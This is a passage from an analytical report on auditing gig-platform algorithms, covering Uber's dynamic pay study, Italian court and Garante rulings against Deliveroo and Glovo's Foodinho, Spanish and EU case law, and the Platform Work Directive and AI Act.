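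The two pay figures divide the same earnings by different numbers of hours, so their ratio gives roughly the share of logged-in time that drivers spent on trips or driving to a pick-up. That share fell from 60% (22.20/37.01) to 53% (19.06/35.91). If it had stayed at 60%, hourly pay including waiting time would have been about £21.50 after the change, only 3% lower than before. Most of the fall in hourly pay including waiting time therefore came from longer waits rather than lower pay while driving.

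The researchers also measured waiting directly and found that in most months since 2023 drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Dynamic pricing may have contributed by deterring passengers, but having more drivers would also increase waiting. One driver at the workshop blamed "10,000 new drivers on the road".

Uber's cut varied widely around its average. The company kept more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others because it paid the driver more than the fare. The average percentage cut per trip can also stay the same while Uber's share of total fares grows. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

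The researchers used this kind of uneven cut to explain why Uber kept 38% more per hour, but there are other possible explanations. Uber would also keep 38% more if its share stayed at 25% and fares rose by 38%, and the study found that passengers were paying more. The researchers do not say whether they adjusted these amounts for inflation, which was high in the UK between the two periods. The "before" period also includes the pandemic. From February 2022 to February 2023, the "original fare" field apparently no longer contained the passenger's fare, so the "before" period ends a year before dynamic pricing began. The researchers noticed the problem because the commission charges disappeared at the same time, and they checked fares from before and after the gap with drivers.

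Before the study appeared, the press reported that Uber took as much as 47% of some fares. An Uber spokesman replied that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its cut had been stable for years. The study supports him in finding that Uber's average cut had not changed, although only 46% of drivers still received an average of 75% or more of the fare. Uber has since begun showing drivers a weekly average in the app. Unlike the researchers, it subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees when calculating its cut.

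To see how the effects differed between drivers, the researchers selected the 114 with data for every month from a year before the change to a year after. These drivers' average hourly pay fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. The average drop of £1.45 is smaller than the £3.14 drop that Binns and colleagues report for the whole sample, though they describe it as larger. Perhaps they adjusted only one pair of figures for inflation.

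### Could drivers still predict their pay?

To test how predictable pay was, the researchers trained linear regression models on more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its length, duration and time of day, and checked whether a model built on one year's trips could predict pay in another. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does only as well as always guessing the average, and negative for a model that does worse.

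| Trips used for training | R² for 2022 | R² for 2023 | R² for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2021 | 0.84 | −20.14 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | 0.86 | −54.02 | −0.22 |
| 2023 | Not tested | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The researchers concluded that drivers' experience from before dynamic pricing might no longer help them guess what a trip would pay. This seems to be supported by the models trained on 2021 and 2022 data, whose accuracy collapsed in 2023. The paper also says that any model trained on data from before 2022 did poorly in 2023 and 2024, but the first row of the table contradicts that. A model trained only on trips from 2017 predicted pay in 2023 and 2024 about as well as in 2022.

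If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless, the 2017 model should have failed too. More likely, Uber began recording one or more of the 60 inputs differently. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, so if an input's values become much larger, the predictions can be very wrong. The "original fare" field shows that Uber's exports changed in this way, though the paper does not list all the inputs. The researchers could test this explanation by removing the inputs one at a time and checking whether the 2022 model's predictions improve.

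### Newer projects and a collective claim

Binns and colleagues describe a similar American project, FairFare, which collects ride-hailing drivers' data to estimate how much of the fare the platforms keep. FairFare influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. An earlier project gathered pay data from workers at Shipt, a US delivery platform, and also found that a new pay algorithm had raised pay for some workers and lowered it for others.

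Worker Info Exchange has gone from research to litigation. In November 2025, its international arm sent Uber a formal letter demanding that it stop using dynamic pay, according to ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). Innsworth Capital agreed to fund the case, Litigation Finance Insider reports. By September 2026, the group had filed a collective action in Amsterdam covering about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

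The group alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates work through solely automated decisions based on profiling, and that it unlawfully trained its algorithm on drivers' past data. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports that UK drivers put their loss at £5,300 a year. As a rough check against the Oxford figures, a driver losing £3.14 an hour, the fall in the whole sample, would lose that much in about 1,700 hours, or 32 hours a week. At £1.45 an hour, the fall among the 114 regular drivers, it would take 70 hours a week. The £5,300 figure is therefore plausible for a full-time driver on the first estimate but not on the second.

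The two comparisons may start from different points, however. The claim dates the harm from 2020, when Uber introduced upfront pricing in the UK, whereas the Oxford study starts from February 2023. If the claim is right, the study's "before" year already includes some of the harm, so its before-and-after comparison understates the total loss. A court using the pooled data will have to decide which change to measure.

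### From a pattern to a rule

The 258 drivers in the study were volunteers from a UK workforce of about 100,000, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up. The sample was also younger, with 58% under 40, compared with 32% of London's licensed private-hire drivers.

If exactly half of all Uber drivers earned less per hour after the change, those who lost would have had to be 4.4 times as likely to volunteer as those who gained to produce a group of 93 who lost and 21 who gained. If they were only twice as likely, about 69% of all drivers would still have lost, compared with 82% of the group. The group may also be biased in the other direction, because it leaves out anyone who stopped driving, and those who lost most had the strongest reason to stop.

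Some findings don't depend on who volunteered. One correctly matched trip is enough to show that Uber sometimes keeps more than half the fare.

Missing data limit what analysts can learn about how Uber allocates trips. To reconstruct one allocation, they would need to know which other drivers were nearby and why Uber passed them over. With one volunteer for every 390 drivers, the data will rarely cover those other drivers.

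Even when a pattern is real, several rules could have produced it. Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose pay held up tended to accept a larger share of the trips offered to them. Uber may reward drivers who accept more, as some at the workshop suspected. But drivers who get better offers also have more reason to accept them, so the higher pay could explain the higher acceptance rate. Past records can't easily separate these explanations. To test them, volunteers could toss a coin each week to decide whether to accept nearly every trip or be choosy, and researchers could compare the offers they received. The drivers would need compensation for the badly paid trips.

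The researchers also found that on trips where Uber took a larger cut, passengers paid more per minute and drivers earned less. They concluded that drivers are worse off when they choose expensive trips. But this pattern can appear even if fares and pay are unrelated. Suppose fares are £12 or £16, pay is £8 or £10, and every combination is equally common. Uber's cut is largest, at 50%, when the fare is £16 and the pay is £8, and smallest, at 17%, when the fare is £12 and the pay is £10. Sorting trips by Uber's cut puts high fares together with low pay, even though drivers earn £9 on average at either fare. The researchers could have avoided this problem by sorting trips by fare and then comparing drivers' pay per minute.

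Pooled data would be more useful alongside the explanations the Court of Appeal ordered. If Uber disclosed the factors that determine pay and their approximate weights, analysts could check them against the 1.5 million trips. A large mismatch would be evidence that the explanation was wrong or incomplete, even if analysts could not work out the real formula.

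## How discrimination was established without outcome statistics

Two Italian courts found discrimination by Deliveroo and Glovo without figures on which groups of riders got fewer shifts. The courts knew roughly how the platforms ranked riders, whereas the Oxford researchers had drivers' pay records but not the rule that set their pay.

The regulators worked out from the scoring rules which workers they would necessarily put at a disadvantage. If a score rewards work on Saturday evenings, anyone who cannot work then will score lower, and no data are needed to see it. This reasoning can show that some people lose out, but finding out how much requires measuring outcomes, for instance by comparing how often older and younger riders get the shifts they want.

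Italian law allows the first approach. Under Legislative Decree 216/2003, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule "may put" people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The company can defend the rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means.

### Deliveroo and the reasons for an absence

In December 2019 three local unions belonging to CGIL, a national trade union confederation, sued Deliveroo over its booking system. The company stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020 and asked for the case to be closed. The Tribunale di Bologna (2020) ruled anyway on 31 December, because the unions also wanted a finding of discrimination and damages. (Fava calls the ranking Frank, but Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a separate program for assigning orders.)

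Deliveroo opened the earliest of three weekly booking times to the best-ranked 15% of riders, the second to the next 25% and the last to everyone else. A rider who testified for the unions said he could book up to 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third. These figures came from his memory alone, though Deliveroo's witness agreed that the first group had more choice. They were the closest thing to outcome data in the case, but they compared riders of different ranks, not strikers with other riders.

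The court reasoned from the scoring rules, without outcome statistics. Riders lost reliability points if they did not log in within 15 minutes of the start of a booked session. A rider who missed a session to strike therefore risked dropping to a later booking time, just like one who missed it for a trivial reason. The court held that treating these different situations alike was indirect discrimination.

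Deliveroo replied that strikers could log in and refuse every order. But riders could log in only from inside the booked zone, so they would have had to turn up at work to strike. Cancelling in advance would have let the company replace them. Deliveroo also said that late cancellations had no effect on the ranking. It told riders otherwise on its website, and the unions' witness said that cancelling late had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him down a group.

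Deliveroo said it did not know why riders missed sessions and did not want to know. Yet its staff made two exceptions, for accidents that affected consecutive shifts and for site failures, using a program that simulated attendance to protect the rider's ranking. The court concluded that the company could consider the reasons for an absence and had chosen not to when riders were on strike.

The protected ground was "personal beliefs", which Italy's Court of Cassation had already interpreted as covering union activity. The Bologna court extended its reasoning to illness, disability and caring for children. But the decree does not list illness or childcare as protected grounds, and in its conclusion the court named only riders who take part in strikes.

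The burden of proof helped the unions. Under Article 28 of Legislative Decree 150/2011, claimants need only provide facts, which may include statistics but do not have to, that make it reasonable to presume discrimination. The company must then disprove it. Here the contract, the website and the witnesses were enough. Deliveroo never explained how it calculated the ranking, and the court held this against the company because it had the information. Deliveroo also failed to prove that the penalty was necessary. The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling.

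According to *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), this was probably Europe's first ruling on algorithmic discrimination. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, classes the case as direct discrimination, although the court called it indirect. The label matters because companies have much less room to justify direct discrimination.

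### Three of Glovo's criteria

CGIL unions in Palermo brought a similar case against Foodinho, separate from their earlier one about information on automated systems. They did not name any courier who had lost work. Foodinho objected that a court could not find discrimination without concrete facts, which could come from statistics. The Tribunale di Palermo (2023) answered that the law allows collective claims even when nobody can identify the individual victims, and that it was enough for the rule to have a real potential to discriminate.

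On 17 November 2023 the court found three of the excellence score's four criteria discriminatory.

| Criterion | Protected ground | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution (orders delivered) | Age, disability, personal or family circumstances | Couriers who can deliver less than their competitors |
| High-demand hours | The same, and religion | Couriers who cannot work at weekend dinner times |
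| No-shows | Union activity | Strikers who stay away from a booked slot |

The unions had also alleged discrimination by gender. The court included it in a heading but not in its findings.

Foodinho argued that few slots filled up completely. The court replied that a rare disadvantage is still a disadvantage, and that choosing one's hours before others is a benefit in itself.

Unlike the Bologna court, the Palermo court did not cite the special rule on the burden of proof. It had little need to, since both sides agreed on how the score worked. Foodinho argued only that the score protected couriers and claimed no business need for it, so the court had no commercial interest to weigh against the harm. A company could plausibly argue that it needs people on Saturday evenings, but it would then have to explain why it could not pay more for those hours.

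A court can also use this kind of reasoning to clear a company. Foodinho allowed a different number of failed facial recognition attempts in each city, from 6 in Padua to 18 in L'Aquila, with 8 in Palermo. The unions called this discrimination by geographical origin. The court rejected the claim, partly because couriers in different cities do not compete for the same slots, and partly because the limit depended on where couriers worked rather than where they came from.

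Foodinho had to pay the unions €40,000 and consult them on a plan to remove the effects of the discrimination.

### Where the details of the rule matter

Reasoning from a rule works only if the rule is described correctly. The Palermo court described contribution as the number of deliveries in the last 28 days, but Foodinho's staff had told the Garante's inspectors that the score covered the last 28 days *of use*. Suppose two couriers each deliver 10 orders per working day, but one works six days a week and the other, who has a sick parent, works three. They deliver 240 and 120 orders over four calendar weeks, but 280 each over 28 days of work. On the staff's description, the courier with the sick parent would lose nothing on contribution, though a carer who worked shorter days would still score lower.

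The religious ground also depends on when the Sabbath ends. The court found that the high-demand hours disadvantaged at least observant Jews, who do not work on the Sabbath. This disadvantage is real but smaller than the criterion alone suggests, because the Sabbath ends at nightfall on Saturday, which in Palermo comes before 6 p.m. in December and after 9 p.m. in late June. An observant courier could therefore work a whole Saturday dinner shift in winter but would miss much of it in summer.

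The no-show criterion may have had little effect on strikers too because, as Foodinho pointed out, it counted for only 5% of the score. The company's other argument, that strikers could check in and refuse every order without penalty, was weaker. According to its own training slides, couriers who handed back every order in a slot lost their "Guaranteed" status.

### Customer feedback and delivery performance

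The unions in Palermo did not challenge the fourth criterion, customer ratings, which made up 33% of the score in Florence. Discrimination is harder to establish from this rule alone, because any bias would come from customers. Counting thumbs up and thumbs down harms some couriers if customers mark them down for their accent or skin colour, and finding out whether this happens requires looking at the ratings.

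Italian law requires companies that use fully automated systems to explain them to workers, including the potentially discriminatory effects of the metrics. In the version of its notice that it gave the Garante in February 2024, Foodinho wrote that no such risk had emerged because the parameters did not consider sex, religion, disability, age, ethnic origin or the other protected characteristics, "even indirectly".

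The Garante rejected this in its 2024 decision. It said it was "entirely evident" that an algorithm based on customer feedback could have discriminatory effects, because the feedback depends on how customers perceive the courier. It added that metrics based strictly on delivery performance could discriminate by age, sex and health. Both claims are plausible, but the Garante reported no measurement of either effect. For example, it did not compare the ratings of men and women, or the scores of younger and older couriers. Elsewhere in the decision, it cited the Palermo ruling as confirmation that couriers needed safeguards.

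Foodinho's answer does not settle the matter either. A formula that leaves out age can still give older couriers lower scores if they cycle more slowly and the formula counts deliveries. "Even indirectly" is a claim about results, and the company would have needed to compare groups of couriers to support it. In the Palermo case, both sides accepted that Foodinho did not know its couriers' personal circumstances.

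Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* notes that in 2021 the Garante faulted Foodinho for having no periodic checks to reduce discriminatory effects, and ordered it to prevent discriminatory use of feedback. Foodinho's 2024 impact assessment still did not address the risk of discrimination.

### What a statistical test would need

To measure discrimination, an auditor would first have to know which couriers belonged to the group in question. The auditor would then compare the groups' access to shifts rather than their scores, because a low score does no harm in a city where every slot has places left. The comparison would have to be limited to slots that both groups were able to work.

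In an invented example, a city has 100 couriers, 20 of whom look after a child or relative on weekend evenings. Couriers who work weekend dinner times get a high score, and the rest get a low score. Of the 80 couriers without caring duties, 60 work those hours. Only 5 of the 20 carers do, because the others cannot find someone to help.

All 100 couriers want the same Tuesday lunchtime slot and are free to work it, but it has only 52 places. The 65 couriers with high scores book first and fill every place, with luck deciding which 52 of them succeed. The average result is as follows.

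| Invented group | Couriers | High score | Get the slot | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caring duties | 80 | 60 | 48 | 60% |
| Caring duties | 20 | 5 | 4 | 20% |

The software applies the same rule to everyone and has no information about caring duties. Even so, carers are only a third as likely as other workers to get a lunchtime slot, though they are equally able to work it.

An auditor who compared only couriers with the same score could easily miss this. Among couriers with high scores, 80% of each group get the slot, and nobody with a low score does. The gap disappears because the score is what disadvantages the carers, so adjusting for it removes the effect the auditor is looking for.

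Choosing a weekend slot would cause the opposite problem. Fewer carers would book it, partly because they could not work then, so the auditor could not tell how much of the gap came from the score.

An auditor using real data would also need enough couriers to rule out chance. Suppose 70% of one group and 60% of another get the slot they want. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 350 couriers in each group, counting one booking attempt per person. Foodinho told the Tribunale di Palermo that only eight of its couriers in the city belonged to any of the unions suing it. If 70% of all couriers got their slots, four or fewer of those eight would get theirs about one time in five by chance, so a statistical test of discrimination against union members in Palermo would have been close to useless.

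### Why authorities seldom have the data

Platforms have little reason to record couriers' religion, health, union membership or caring duties, so inspectors may find no such records to copy. The GDPR also prohibits using data on health, religion and union membership unless an exception applies. Workers have good reason to support that rule, because a company could use a list of union members against them. Volunteers could give researchers these details along with their booking records, but there might be few volunteers in each group.

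Company records probably also omit failed attempts to book, because a company needs to know who booked a slot but not who opened the calendar, found it full and gave up. Foodinho's occupancy table did not include these couriers.

Foodinho had records that could show couriers' age and sex. It kept copies of their identity documents and almost certainly had their tax codes, because it prepared their invoices. An Italian tax code contains a person's date of birth, sex and place of birth, or country of birth for those born abroad. In its February 2024 notice, the company said it kept excellence scores and booked slots for ten years after a contract ended, which the Garante found unlawfully long.

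With those records, the Garante could have compared customer ratings by country of birth, or scores and bookings by age and sex, for couriers across Italy. Without records of failed booking attempts, it could not have measured access to slots exactly, but it could have checked whether older couriers who worked similar hours had lower scores and got fewer places in the slots that filled up first.

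## Legal limits on what an auditor can demand

Foodinho refused to say how many people across the Glovo group could see data on couriers in other countries. It argued that its Spanish parent, GlovoApp23, ran the platform and set the access levels, and that the group's other companies answered to their own countries' authorities. It also argued that the Garante had no power to examine the platform, because that was a matter for Spain's AEPD.

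If the second argument had succeeded, a multinational platform could have kept national inspectors away from its software by owning it in another country.

### The dispute over Spain's role

Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country of an organisation's main establishment normally acts as lead authority for its cross-border processing. Processing is cross-border if it takes place through establishments in several member states, or if a single establishment's processing substantially affects people in several.

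The Garante held that neither condition applied. It had examined only what Foodinho did with the data of people working in Italy, under contracts that Foodinho itself had signed. Under an October 2019 agreement between the two companies, Foodinho was the controller and GlovoApp23 the processor.

The Garante added that Foodinho was a separate legal entity and so not an "establishment" of its parent. This is the weakest part of its reasoning, because a subsidiary with its own legal personality can be an establishment, according to the GDPR's preamble. The better argument is that Foodinho decided why and how to use its couriers' data. Even that is debatable, since Foodinho could not alter the order-assignment algorithm, and the employee who closed Sebastian Galassi's account did not know how the automatic e-mails worked. If the Spanish company made the main decisions, how a contract labels the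 companies should not determine which one is the controller.

Foodinho had weak grounds for saying so, because it had told the Garante in December 2022 that it was the controller. That answer also undermined its refusal to say how many people had access. The GDPR lets an authority demand the information it needs from processors as well as controllers. It also requires a processor to give its controller the information needed to show compliance, so Foodinho could have asked its parent for the number.

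In the first investigation, the Garante found some cross-border processing in 2019 and informed the Spanish authority, the AEPD. According to the Garante's summary of the first order, the AEPD agreed on 21 November 2019 that Italy could handle the case because the processing substantially affected only riders working in Italy. In the second investigation, the Garante concluded that none of the processing it was examining crossed a border, so it did not need Spain's agreement.

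### Two courts and a €2.6 million fine

Foodinho challenged the first decision in a Milan court and won in April 2022. According to *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*, the court accepted that the Garante could act against an Italian company wholly owned by a foreign one. But the €2.6 million fine was 7.29% of Foodinho's annual turnover, and the court thought the legal maximum was 4%. It also believed it had no power to reduce the fine, so it annulled the decision.

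The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, reversed this on 22 September 2023. The 4% limit replaces the fixed maximum of €20 million only for companies with turnover above €500 million, so Foodinho's fine was 13% of the maximum. The court also held that judges may change the amount of a fine without annulling the whole decision.

The court gave the Garante a narrower victory on jurisdiction. According to the official summary of the Corte di Cassazione's *Ordinanza n. 27189 del 22/09/2023* (2023), whether a foreign parent directs the processing is a question of fact that judges must decide by looking at the riders' individual contracts. Another platform could arrange its contracts so that the parent company signs with workers in every country. If the parent also makes the decisions about their data, the authority in its home country will probably lead, as the Dutch authority does for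 Uber.

The Court of Cassation sent the case back to a lower court, but Foodinho did not resume it, so the 2021 decision became final. In December 2023 the company was still asking the Garante to suspend the second investigation until the first case was over.

EDRi has told unions and campaigners in countries such as Germany, Portugal and Croatia that they can use the 2024 Italian decision without repeating the investigation. That is reasonable for facts about software the whole group shares. But the decision does not bind other authorities, and the Garante itself argued that it concerned only what Foodinho did in Italy. An authority elsewhere would still need to check the local company's role, contracts and settings, especially because the score's weights differed even between Italian cities.

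### What Spain's authority added

According to DataGuidance's *Spain*, the Garante contacted the AEPD after finding a problem with access to riders' data on the platform during a 2019 investigation. On 7 March 2023, the AEPD fined GlovoApp23 €550,000 because its permissions system let staff see courier data they did not need for their work, including data on couriers in other countries. The AEPD also reprimanded the company for not telling couriers that the excellence score led to automated decisions.

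GlovoApp23 appealed without contesting the facts. The AEPD rejected the appeal and explained, in its *Resolución de recurso de reposición*, why it had not also fined the company for the missing information. Glovo had described the score to couriers in videos and on a blog, though it had not said that the score involved automated decisions.

The Spanish fine came 44 months after the Italian inspectors' first visit. The AEPD caused part of the delay by missing the nine-month deadline for deciding its first case, so it had to open a second on the same facts. GlovoApp23 called opening the second case an abuse. The AEPD replied that Spanish law allows a new case until the time limit for punishing the infringement expires.

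The cooperation also produced a second test of the claim that people made the decisions. GlovoApp23 submitted an expert report on 16,175 log entries from 20 March to 1 April 2020. The expert classed 38.6% of them, or about 6,200, as manual interventions in which 29 operators removed couriers from booked slots. In part of that period, six operators also increased the number of places in a slot 13 times.

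These figures have the same weakness as the 198 changes in Foodinho's Italian report, though they look far more impressive. An operator who removes a courier from a slot has not decided who could book it first. The AEPD found that the software set the booking order, and that people changed it only when a courier complained. It added that the GDPR requires the chance to complain to a person as a safeguard for automated decisions, so having that safeguard cannot prove that no decisions were automated. The sample also came from the first weeks of Spain's Covid lockdown, which may not have been typical.

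Foodinho said in 2019 that the score was based on a courier's last 50 orders, but one component required 60. The AEPD's description of the score also helps to explain this discrepancy. In the Spanish version, customer and shop feedback covered the last 50 orders, while the high-demand component covered the last 28 days. Foodinho's staff had probably described the 50-order window as if it applied to every component.

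The AEPD's work did not fully resolve the problem of cross-border access. The AEPD wrote that the permissions had "at first" broken the rules and that Glovo had then fixed problems as they came up with software "patches". Yet in December 2022 an Italian manager could still open a live map of couriers in any city where Glovo operated. Foodinho told the Garante in February 2024 that staff of group companies abroad did not have the live-map permission, but did not say how many had held it before.

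### Who decides what is secret

A company that accepts an authority's jurisdiction may still claim that its formula is a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this argument in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract.

An Austrian phone company refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked for an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score that indicated very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had met its duty, although it had added nothing since the judgment.

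A second Austrian court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need, including the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after CK's.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The company must give this explanation concisely and intelligibly, even if its system is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. It might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

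Foodinho could tell the courier in Florence whose weighted total was 3.09 that a value of 3 instead of 1 for high-demand slots would have raised the total to 3.43. The explanation would be quite useful if it also said how much earlier the courier could then have booked. But the courier would have to trust the company about the 17% weight used in the calculation. To test the explanation, an analyst would need the formula, or enough other couriers' scores to estimate it.

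The Court assigned that kind of checking mainly to authorities and judges. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance.

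The ruling therefore gives a regulator more access than it gives a worker or an independent researcher. Staff at data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy, so a company has little reason to withhold a formula from them. But if the authority reads the formula without running it on real records, it may pass on an explanation that is clear but wrong.

### Italy's transparency decree

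Since August 2022, Italy's Legislative Decree 104/2022, known as the transparency decree, has required companies to tell workers about automated systems that manage or monitor them, so Italian workers do not have to rely only on access requests. A company must explain a system's purpose, logic and main parameters, how the company checks and corrects automated decisions, and how accurate, robust and secure the system is. It must also state which measures of accuracy it uses and whether those measures could have discriminatory effects.

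Accuracy is hard to define for a score like Glovo's, because no courier has a true excellence score to compare it with. The inputs are easier to check. For example, a company could report how often it recorded a no-show for a courier who had checked in.

The decree also gives unions a right to the information. Workers can ask for more detail, which the company must provide in writing within 30 days. When the Garante asked Foodinho in December 2022 how it complied, the company cited an onboarding video, its website, a newsletter, "voluntary meetings" and the contract. Unions could have reviewed them all without learning the scoring weights.

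CGIL unions sued, and on 20 June 2023 a court in Palermo ordered Foodinho to give them the information, after rejecting the company's unproven claim that people took part in the decisions. A court in Turin also ruled against Foodinho that August. Both courts treated the company's refusal to provide the information as anti-union conduct, a ground on which Italian law allows unions, but not individual couriers, to sue.

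The Palermo case also helped the Garante. Foodinho had given the court a list of the situations in which the software automatically removed couriers from a slot, and inspectors asked about that list in July 2023.

By then, the amendment of May 2023 had weakened the law by limiting the duty to "fully" automated systems and exempting systems protected by industrial or commercial secrecy. Foodinho adopted its first notice under the decree two weeks after the amendment, and told the Garante that the notice covered "partially automated" processes. If that description was correct, the law no longer required the company to give couriers the notice.

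The Italian secrecy exemption resembles the Austrian rule that the Court of Justice rejected, but the ruling does not automatically remove it. The Court was interpreting the GDPR's right of access, while the exemption limits a separate national duty. A courier can still make an access request and have an authority or court examine the secrecy claim. A union has no right of access of its own, so couriers would have to authorise it to act for them.

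### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), adopted in 2024, covers systems that "take or support" decisions. This avoids much of the argument about human involvement, because a platform must explain its scoring system even if an employee makes the final decision.

| Subject | What the directive requires of platforms |
|---|---|
| Information | Tell workers, their representatives and, on request, authorities the main parameters, their relative importance, and the grounds for closing accounts or refusing pay |
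| Human oversight | Evaluate at least every two years how automated decisions affect workers, including equal treatment, and give the staff responsible the power to override decisions |
| Account restrictions | Have a person decide whether to restrict, suspend or close an account |
| Review | Explain decisions, give written reasons for closing an account by the day it takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks |
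| Expert help | Let workers' representatives use an expert of their choice, and pay for the expert if the platform has more than 250 workers in the country |

The rule on account restrictions would have affected Glovo most. A person would have to decide on each block that its system had imposed automatically, even for a reason as simple as undeposited cash. Staff could manage this at the 2022 rate of about 148 blocks a day across Italy, but inspectors would again have to find out whether staff considered each case or just confirmed the software's suggestion.

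The two-yearly evaluation could fill a gap in the Italian cases, where nobody compared outcomes for different groups of couriers. Platforms must give the results to workers' representatives, and authorities can request them. But the platform carries out the evaluation itself, and its choices could affect the result. For example, comparing only couriers with the same score would hide any disadvantage the score had caused.

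Courts and authorities must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material, with measures to protect it. An expert working for a union could help decide what to ask for. However, only representatives of workers with an employment relationship have the right to an expert, and Foodinho insisted that its couriers were self-employed. The directive makes that position harder to argue by introducing a rebuttable presumption of employment (Parekh and Bell, *EU Platform Work Directive*). A union might still have to win a dispute about employment status before it could make the platform pay for an expert.

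Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and many were running late. In August 2026, Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported that Germany had not published a draft law by 28 September. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the government for a bill on 25 September. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, published before the deadline, reported that Hungary had taken no steps.

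Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, auditors there have to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national rules. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a duty to pay for an expert.

### The AI Act and proposed changes to the GDPR

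The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to evaluate workers, decide on promotion or dismissal, or assign tasks based on people's behaviour or characteristics. The authorities that enforce the Act can demand the developer's documentation and the data used to train and test such a system. They can demand its source code only if they need it to check that the system meets the Act's requirements and other ways of checking have failed or proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation and, if it is not enough, ask for a technical test.

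These powers would have been of limited use in auditing Glovo's score. The Act defines AI systems by their ability to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Glovo's score is a weighted total of four measures, so it probably falls outside that definition, however much it affects a courier's income. It also has no training data to inspect. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive apply to such a score whether or not it counts as AI.

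If a system does qualify, its developer must hand over documents and code. At Glovo, the developer would probably be the Spanish parent, so an Italian authority would again need information from a company in another country. The developer's documents would not show what happened to a particular courier, so an auditor investigating that would need the operating records of the company that uses the system.

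The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. Under the postponed timetable, a developer does not yet have to produce much of the documentation that authorities would ask for.

The European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception for automated decisions even if a person could have made them. This would change little for Foodinho, because the Garante had already accepted that the exception applied, and the company would still have to provide the safeguards it requires.

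A second proposal could do more damage to outside audits. It would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. People do not currently have to give a reason for asking. The 258 Uber drivers whose records went into the Oxford study wanted to know about their pay, and a company could argue that this had nothing to do with data protection. The drivers could reply that the right exists to let people check how a company uses their data, but they might have to win that argument before they received any files.

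## What regulators ordered and what companies changed

The Garante fined Foodinho in both decisions and ordered it to change how it used couriers' data. The table sorts the main orders by what the company had to do. It draws on the Garante's English summary of the June 2021 decision and the text of the November 2024 decision.

| Kind of order | June 2021 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | None | Facial recognition; GPS while the app is in the background |
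| Delete | Set proper storage periods | Delete biometric data within 30 days; set proper storage periods |
| Disclose | Correct the privacy notice, processing records and impact assessment | Correct the notice and impact assessment; rewrite the messages about closed accounts; show an icon when GPS is on |
| Human review | Let couriers obtain human intervention, give their view and contest decisions | The same, with trained staff who can ignore the algorithm's output |
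| Limit data flows | Match staff access to each person's tasks | Limit what outside companies receive; check every six months who can see Italian couriers' data through cross-country access |
| Test | Check fairness and accuracy regularly; prevent discriminatory use of feedback | Check correctness and accuracy regularly; prevent discriminatory use of feedback |
| Follow labour law | Respect the limits on remote surveillance | The same; stop penalising couriers who decline work |

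The 2024 list is longer mainly because the second investigation covered more, including account closures and the app's traffic. The Garante's orders were much the same on the subjects that both lists cover.

Italy's data protection authority let Foodinho keep ranking couriers by its excellence score if the company explained and checked the score, let couriers contest the results, and didn't use the score to punish them for declining work.

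The Garante's order on human review became more demanding between 2021 and 2024. The 2021 order essentially repeated the rights in Article 22. In 2024 the Garante added that reviewers must be trained and free to disregard the algorithm, so that they would not rely on it automatically. An inspector could check the training records and software permissions fairly quickly, but would also need a count of reversed decisions to find out whether reviewers ever overruled the algorithm.

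The surveillance order could have given unions some influence over the tracking. Italian law restricts tools that can monitor workers remotely to certain purposes, such as safety or organising work, and requires a union agreement first or, failing that, authorisation from the labour inspectorate. Foodinho had not followed this procedure.

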